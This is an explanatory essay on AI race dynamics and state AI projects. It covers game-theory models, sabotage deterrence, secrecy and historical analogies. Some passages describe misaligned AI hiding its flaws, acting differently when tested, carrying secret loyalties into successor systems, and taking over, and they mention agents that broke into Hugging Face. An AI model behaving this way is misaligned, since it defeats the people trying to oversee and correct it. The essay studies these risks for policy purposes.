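Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The follower can win only by setting its safety more than *D* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower's expected utility from letting the leader win is *s*(1 − *e*). If the follower undercuts the leader instead, it wins with safety just below *s* − *D*, which is also roughly its expected utility. Undercutting is better for the follower when *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader anticipates this and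 lowers its safety to *D*/*e*, where the follower no longer gains by undercutting, or stays at 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.8 would be undercut, because the follower could expect a payoff of almost 0.6 by undercutting and only 0.4 by conceding. If the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 and the follower has no reason to undercut. The leader therefore wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead, the chance is 80% at an enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of 0.2. If the teams are exactly level, disaster is certain at any enmity above zero.

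Neither team in this model wants a disaster or misjudges the odds. At an enmity of 0.5, both would do better if both took full precautions. The leader would still win. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could then get almost 0.8 by cheating, so the arrangement would fail unless something enforced it.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1, where the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

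| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind the leader. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than recklessness. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

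Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, which suggests that better spying could make a race worse. But the model only covers information about capability, and governments that could see each other's precautions might agree to keep them. The model doesn't include such agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues recommend them as a way out of the race and warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust they need.

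### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is the level of enmity, *e*. It is the loss from being beaten divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured relative to victory. If the disaster is human extinction, and a government thinks that ten times worse than a rival's safe victory, its enmity is only 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. Governments that want their people to survive should therefore race fairly carefully, provided they understand the risk.

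Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would think more like the Cold Warriors who said "better dead than Red", and would accept a risk of disaster above 10%. A state that counts defeat as the end of its existence has an enmity close to 1, meaning that it sees losing the race as almost as bad as disaster.

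The model also assumes that everyone knows how dangerous each shortcut is. A government that thought superintelligence could not escape control would see no risk in dropping precautions, so even a mild rivalry would be enough to make it drop them. Experts disagree so widely about the danger that a government seems at least as likely to make this mistake as to gamble deliberately.

Other assumptions in the model may make the race look worse than it is. Precautions don't always slow development. An agent that cheats on its tests wastes its developer's time, so a company has commercial reasons to fix it. The winner may not keep its whole advantage if the loser can copy the technology a few months later. Teams in the model also can't stay out of the race, attack each other or merge, as governments can.

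### The case for racing

The model also supports an argument for racing, because a team with a bigger lead can be more careful. If the leader's advantage grew from 0.2 to 0.5 at an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to zero. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in June 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then use part of it for safety work once AI began to improve itself. He thought this lead would also let Washington negotiate international safety rules. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last indefinitely.

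Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued later that year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority, and he still considers a Chinese lead a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much, and why anyone expects Americans to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

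As its top recommendation in November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Congress would give AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and funding, and the Pentagon would prioritise their supplies. Congress has not created such a programme, and the Genesis Mission is not one.

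The fear of a careless rival is the hardest part of this case to answer. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose racing, show in *The Manhattan Trap* how it could persuade a rational government. Suppose American officials think that if they build a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. If they hold back, they think there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and they consider a Chinese victory as bad as a Chinese loss of control. Building it themselves halves the chance of the worst outcome. This result depends on treating the 20% as fixed. If an agreement could bring it below 10%, the officials should prefer to hold back.

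Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a lead would make the winner careful. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a government willing to give up some of its advantage for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. The plan also depends on China's government letting the United States finish building superintelligence, and then either accepting American terms or being overthrown with tolerable losses.

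Trying to widen a lead can also frighten the follower. If an American push raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level in the model would stay at 0.4. The lead may be shrinking anyway. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that China is closing the technology gap, and in the model a closer race is more dangerous.

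### The Manhattan Project as a guide

The nuclear comparison has spread well beyond the commission. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much power individuals hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, while much of the harm from a released model would come later, from the people who use it. Governments have never released nuclear weapons for the public to use and improve. She wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

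The history of the Manhattan Project also weighs against racing. The United States built the bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience. Soviet spies had meanwhile copied much of the design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, only four years after the first American test.

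An AI version of the Manhattan Project would be harder to hide than Los Alamos was. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the American desert, full of chips and easy for satellites to spot. Many of the best researchers to staff it would be Chinese citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to try to stop the project rather than wait for the United States to dominate China or lose control of the AI.

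### Would the winner be better off?

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the case for racing but argue that they support not racing. A race to superintelligence makes sense only if the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and governments understand this. China would then see an American project close to success as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war limited.

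The United States could avoid a Chinese attack if China didn't realise what superintelligence meant, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to keep its project secret, but the enormous data centres and the electricity they need would be hard to hide. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Spies could help China keep up, but if they failed, China would have more reason to attack.

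The same premises make loss of control more likely. To overwhelm every rival before they caught up, an AI would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would let a handful of people overpower the rest of their country. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that an American victory would preserve the democracy it was supposed to protect.

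The argument about war is the easiest of these to dispute. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither country is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They still think a government might take the risk if it saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. A race could also tempt a weaker nuclear power to let AI make launch decisions, because a machine could respond faster to a surprise attack.

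From these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If the United States expects China to hold back, holding back is worth 10 and racing is worth 2. If it expects China to race, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. This difference is why Katzke and Futerman think checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

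The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would also show restraint. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. People who want to race often believe that winning alone is worth more, because they expect an American victory to produce a freer and safer world than a standoff with China would. The disagreement is about how good a lone victory would be, which game theory can't settle.

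Newer models also reach different conclusions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In a nuclear standoff, the threat of retaliation makes it safe to wait. Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by striking first and 100 more if the enemy retaliates. By the paper's formula, a strike with a 50% chance of destroying the enemy's weapons makes sense only if victory is worth more than 102 units, and one with a 10% chance only if victory is worth more than 910. But the loser of an AI race could not retaliate. It would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI, so staying out would not protect it.

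### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state that is behind in the race could sabotage the leader's project, as well as cut its own precautions. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now at Meta. They argue that a state that built superintelligence could dominate all the others if it kept control, and that everyone might die if it didn't. Other states would have reason to stop it in either case, and a state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try building superintelligence. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

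Sabotage could start quietly and become more violent:

- spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings
- secretly corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often
- openly attacking the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power
- bombing the data centre
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think the threat of sabotage already exists and governments should make it more predictable. They recommend putting data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They suggest the main trigger for sabotage should be AI research with no human involvement.

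Critics object that this trigger is too vague. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast it with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. A country could automate its research a little at a time and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Small acts of sabotage could also show where the line is before anyone used missiles.

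For the threat to work, rivals must also be able to detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system, as David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He warns that automated research might produce one in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most projections. Nobody has seen such a process, so there is little evidence for either estimate.

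Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still make the country spend time and money on defences, and that ignoring the threat would reveal the country's intentions. Their claim is weaker than the original, because they concede that some states might race anyway and defend sabotage as a way to slow them down.

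Slowing the leader down reduces the danger only if the follower also stops or slows down, which people in this debate mostly overlook. In the race model, safety depends on the size of the lead. Sabotage that set back the leading country but left the follower free to continue would shrink that lead, and both would have more reason to skip precautions.

A policy of sabotage could also start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say this risk comes from superintelligence itself and would exist without their proposal. That is partly true, but the policy would add opportunities for mistakes. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as useful cover for a saboteur, but it also means a government could mistake such a failure for an attack. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face attacked a military laboratory, its government might suspect a foreign state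 before it suspected an escaped AI.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later estimated the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would delay AI by at least six months. He thought it 70% likely that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave China nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he thought it 60% likely that it would cause a delay that long, and 60% likely that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they give some reason to doubt the claim that deterrence is already in place.

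The proposal also conflicts with ordinary security policy. A project kept open to foreign sabotage is easier to steal from, and a thief who copied the model's weights could join the race at little cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) instead recommends that the United States publicly threaten sanctions and other penalties against any country that steals or sabotages American AI. A government that wanted both policies would have to justify sabotaging other countries' projects while punishing sabotage of its own.

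### Are states racing to superintelligence?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that several American companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. It warns that foreign governments may fear that the United States would use such AI to threaten their survival, and may be tempted to attack first. A race between companies can look like a national programme to other countries, especially when Trump writes "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

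The American government's behaviour is less consistent. It uses competition with China as an argument against regulating AI, as a government in a race would. But it has also repeatedly loosened its export controls, and lets Nvidia sell China the powerful H200 chip under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to sell its main rival this equipment if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

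They also find little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost all of this story. Technology companies have an interest in spreading it because it helps them resist regulation. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction to constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities. China's official plans, which focus on adopting AI, support this.

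Chinese companies may differ less from American ones than this suggests. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to close the gap in AI that improves itself. In November, the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs noted in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. Within days, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Two governments racing regardless of the risk would be unlikely to talk this way in public, though such statements do not commit them to much.

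Countries can enter a race because they overestimate a rival. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare the American reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek in January 2025 with the shock of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Fear after Sputnik led American politicians to warn of a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union ahead. The United States greatly expanded its missile force, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it was the Soviet Union that had fewer missiles. Rendall and colleagues think something similar could happen with AI, since China may decide to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is already racing.

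A real state race would probably leave traces. A government might divert chips and electricity from commercial services, start directing a leading company's research, or exempt its researchers from safety tests they previously had to pass. It might also stop its scientists from travelling or publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Some such restrictions already exist. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, but a government that only wanted to protect trade secrets might do the same.

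## Is AI research more dangerous in government hands?

A government could build dangerous AI even without a rival to race. It can make its research secret by law, it may want AI for war, and it can exempt itself from rules that bind everyone else. Control of very powerful AI could also help a few officials seize and keep power. Only some of these dangers could lead to extinction. Supporters of a government project reply that companies have weaker security and stronger reasons to rush.

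### Fewer people to find a mistake

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures, 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described how secrecy could lead to disaster. By AGI he means AI that matches the best people at every mental task. He expects the first project that builds it to hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems, because its leaders would fear that disclosure would provoke a public backlash and speed up competitors. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the new systems were misaligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of those people's concerns justified a delay. The project would consult few outside experts, because any of them might leak the secret.

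Some alignment failures make an AI try to hide the problem. Developers can usually find and fix the others, but a hidden failure could be disastrous the first time it happens if the AI is more capable than its developers and already has wide access to their computers. The developers would then lose control of the AI, so secrecy could contribute to human extinction.

A subtle flaw is more likely to be caught when more experts look for it. If each expert has a 2% chance of spotting it, 30 working independently would miss it 55% of the time, and 300 would miss it 0.2% of the time. Real reviewers are less independent than this. People who trained together and report to the same boss tend to overlook the same things, so a closed project has less varied reviewers as well as fewer of them.

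Kokotajlo proposes that a company give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it uses internally, and publish its argument that the model is safe. Hostile groups would then learn sooner what AI can do, but he thinks China would find out anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Companies also keep AI research secret. The project Kokotajlo describes is run by a company that has confided in the president. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that regulators need information to oversee the models companies keep to themselves, but could get that information only through oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may run internal models with fewer safeguards, though it admits this is speculative. It also notes that companies are likely to find many flaws only after something has failed.

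A government can enforce secrecy more strictly than a company can. A company can fire or sue an employee who reveals a danger, but a government can imprison that person and keep the evidence out of open court. Kokotajlo expects that a president who was already in on the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

### What armies want from AI

A company loses customers if its chatbot helps someone break into a bank, but a spy agency may want a model that can do that. Officials might order a model that finds flaws in enemy networks, deceives enemy commanders or designs weapons. Developers would train it in those skills and remove the training that makes commercial models refuse such requests. Someone might then connect it to weapons. It would then have control of key physical systems and skill at deception, two of the four things that RAND's researchers thought an AI would need to kill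 everyone.

The more likely harms are smaller than extinction, such as an attack on the wrong target or a war that nobody intended. Extinction would also require the AI to pursue it, or at least to act without regard for human survival, and to keep running without human help. The danger would be greatest in a crisis. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that an army facing a threat to its country's existence might see using poorly vetted AI as the lesser evil.

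Armies also have good reasons to be careful, because a weapon they can't control can kill their own soldiers. Companies do dangerous research too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test set by a company. The same research can make everyone safer if those who find weaknesses in software report them so that they can be repaired.

Military secrecy can prevent software flaws from being repaired. The NSA found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows, kept it secret for about five years and built a hacking tool to exploit it. Someone stole the tool, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, ransomware using the tool forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, and a second attack in June caused about $10 billion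 in damage worldwide. An AI model trained to find hundreds of such flaws would be more valuable to steal.

### Who can waive the rules

Governments write the laws on research and can exempt their own agencies. They can also classify the exemption, so that people harmed by the research don't know they have grounds for complaint. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients without their informed consent. The first names became public only in 1993, when a newspaper identified five patients.

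Officials might train AI models on citizens' private messages, test persuasion methods on people who had not consented, or let weapons choose human targets without supervision. These would be serious wrongs, but none would kill everyone. Waiving a rule could lead to extinction if the rule was keeping a dangerous model switched off. For example, a project might have promised to stop training at a certain level of ability, and a president might order it to continue because of an intelligence report about China.

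*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for an American government project without taking a position on whether one should exist. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to forbid training a new model or extending a model's permissions. Technical staff would report on risks at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power (adjusted for better methods), and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. The level of ability that triggered a report would be well below the level that triggered a halt, to leave time to react.

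Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel. A representative would argue for them so they could stay anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

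All these safeguards could work if leaders wanted them to. If a president were determined to defy the board, the law would support the board, but Congress or the courts would have to enforce it, and both might learn of the dispute too late. A company's safety board has the same problem with its chief executive, but a government can intervene from outside the company.

### A coup with few accomplices

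Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that put his orders above the law. An insider at an AI project could train a system to be secretly loyal to the insider. That system would help build the next one and pass on the loyalty, until an army unknowingly bought weapons loyal to the insider. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack an army's machines.

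A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup when the rest of the army did not intervene, so a plotter would not need to control all of it. All these scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design, and most also assume that governments or armies rely on that AI.

The direct result of an AI-enabled coup would be a dictatorship, which could be permanent if machines did the work of the people who might otherwise have overthrown it. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-Enabled Coups* links such a coup to the risk of extinction, because a person who uses AI to seize a country has to trust the AI with that power and can't easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI was secretly misaligned, it could then take over on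 its own behalf.

According to Forethought, the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Company executives are best placed to plant secret loyalties in their AI systems because they control the training. Presidents and generals are better placed to demand open obedience because they already have a right to give orders. A single government project would combine these powers, so Forethought advises governments to avoid one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

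### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons programme combined secrecy, military aims and disregard for the law. The Soviet Union was a founding party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Countries signed the convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. The United States had decided in November 1969 to end its own offensive programme. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to create a large new one based on the latest biotechnology, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

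The programme continued for nearly two decades after the ban. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, civilian ministries and a supposedly commercial drug company, Biopreparat. Outsiders learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

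American secrecy may have made things worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises research by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas on a campaign in the late 1960s in which the United States falsely implied that it had a hidden biological weapons programme. They think this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped.

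On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant called Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. A faulty filter caused the leak, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

An American and Russian team reconstructed the accident more than ten years later from gravestones, pathologists' autopsy notes and interviews with families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that 60 of the 66 patients the team could map had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from the compound to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Some victims were reservists who had come to a nearby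 army base for classes that began on 2 April. That was the only day between their arrival and the first known illness when the wind blew along the line.

Meselson and colleagues documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors, while the Russian government's list for compensating families had 68 names. Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, and at least 14 people had died by then, according to the team's table. Most of the others who would die were still alive, and some did not fall ill until May. If the army had told the city's doctors on the first day, the doctors could have given antibiotics to everyone downwind. Instead, posters warned people about uninspected meat.

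When Soviet physicians presented the false meat theory in the United States in 1988, Matthew Meselson and three of his future co-authors thought it plausible, though they wanted more evidence. Some Soviet officials knew it was false. In 1990 Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, brought the foreign ministry a written denial to send to the British and Americans. The deputy minister told Alibek that he knew none of it was true.

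This case shows that a state can break a treaty on a large scale for years and cover up a fatal accident, even from the doctors treating the victims. It is weaker evidence about extinction, since anthrax rarely spreads from person to person and a cloud of spores thins out as it travels, whereas an escaped AI might be able to copy itself. The Soviet engineers also knew what their filter was for and how to test it, while nobody has an equally reliable way to test whether an AI is misaligned. The Soviet government faced no free press or independent courts, so the truth might have come out sooner in a democracy, although the plutonium injections also stayed hidden for a long time.

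### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion would heat the surrounding air so much that nitrogen nuclei could fuse. The energy released would heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Other physicists soon calculated that this would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The best-known version of the calculation, report LA-602 by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test.

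The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it, so they compared the two rates. Very hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation that escapes. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they chose the most dangerous assumption. For example, they treated nitrogen as far more reactive than they expected it to be, and assumed that the energy from each reaction stayed where it was released. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

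The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken about 1,500 tonnes of bomb fuel, burned completely, and the bomb of July 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The report concluded, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". But the report also recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In 1979 two physicists at another American weapons laboratory ruled out the reaction in both the air and the oceans.

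The Manhattan Project, a secret military project, took an extinction risk seriously and got the answer right. Inside Science reports that the physicist Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, later said it would have been better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The project employed many of the best physicists alive, so it lost less by excluding outsiders than most secret projects would. Yet a small group settled the question for everyone, and Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that they had raised it with civilian leaders.

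American weapons scientists later made a serious mistake in predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. They expected about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb reacted when they had assumed it would hardly do so. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. A similar oversight in the calculation about the atmosphere could have been far worse if the true margin of safety had been small.

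AI researchers have no safety analysis as solid as LA-602. LA-602 could set an upper limit on the danger because the physical laws involved were known. No theory predicts which aims a model will acquire in training, and Kokotajlo notes that rocket engineers, who do have good theories, still lose rockets. The bomb's designers also had to answer one main question about one reaction, while an AI project faces a new decision with each more capable model. A misaligned AI might also behave differently when it is being tested, a problem the bomb's designers did not have with nitrogen.

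### The case for a government project

The best-known argument for a government project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks it absurd to leave superintelligence to start-ups, and predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge and become Pentagon contractors, like aircraft makers, without their researchers becoming public employees.

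His first argument concerns security. He thinks that no private company could protect a model's weights from an all-out attempt by Chinese intelligence to steal them, but that the government could vet researchers strictly, watch them constantly, have them work in rooms built for handling secrets and guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory already. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more cautious RAND report, which concluded that stopping theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help.

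Aschenbrenner also worries that if superintelligence became the world's most powerful weapon, a private company's chief executive would in effect command it and might be able to overthrow the government. Elected governments already control nuclear weapons through laws, courts and officers who can refuse illegal orders, and these checks have lasted for generations. Checks within companies have a poor record by comparison. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within five days he was back and most of the board was leaving.

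A government could also pause its research more easily than a company could. A company that pauses for three months to investigate a warning sign may lose customers and investors to a competitor that carries on. A taxpayer-funded project has no customers to lose, and if it had absorbed the other American laboratories, none of them could overtake it during the pause. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes this as using some of the lead for safety. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI were improving from week to week.

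Pooling chips and staff would also make the project bigger than any single company. The law may already permit this. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets a president decide who gets scarce supplies and make companies accept defence contracts. The government could stop anyone else from training a frontier model by taking most of the chips, and it wouldn't have to formally take over a company to do so, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

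Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident the government would be competent. American officials wasted more than a year before starting the Manhattan Project in earnest, and at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. Even the vice-president did not know about the bomb. Aschenbrenner would not repeat that degree of secrecy, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of a government AI project.

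Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far done worse than his technical ones. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by 21 May 2026, no laboratories had merged and Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner expected. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so it is too early to call him wrong.

The security argument is strong, but the vetting that keeps out spies also keeps out critics who could provide outside scrutiny. As a compromise, Kokotajlo proposes guarding the weights closely while publishing what the systems can do and why their makers think they are safe. Governments are also vulnerable to theft, as the loss of the NSA's hacking tools showed. A government that is able to pause may not want to, just as the Manhattan Project continued after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb.

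### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the choice in the most detail. It compares a single project with several competing ones on racing, security against theft and concentration of power.

A single government project would end racing between Western companies, but the benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, because companies examine each other's products for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips might speed up the American effort and widen its lead, but bureaucracy might slow it down, and China might respond with a merger of its own. Pausing would also be politically harder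 if the government had presented the project to voters as a race against China.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a much more tempting target, and spies might attack it harder and earlier. If it grew larger than all the separate companies combined, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than they did. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. Forethought sees no reason in principle why that would fail, but says its researchers are not experts on the subject.

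Forethought leans against merging AI projects into one because a merger could concentrate power. No competitor would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the project would be closer to the president. A well-designed project could include checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but these would be government policy, which a powerful project might later ignore. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good. It thinks that whether either arrangement is done well matters more than the number of projects.

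This judgement depends heavily on how likely someone thinks AI takeover is. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of takeover by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If the chance of takeover was 10%, the merger would lower it by two percentage points and raise the chance of dictatorship by three. If it was 40%, the merger would lower it by eight points and still raise the chance of dictatorship by three. Forethought's researchers put the risk from misalignment below 10%, and say they could be wrong about the trade-off if it is higher. They also doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of takeover by much.

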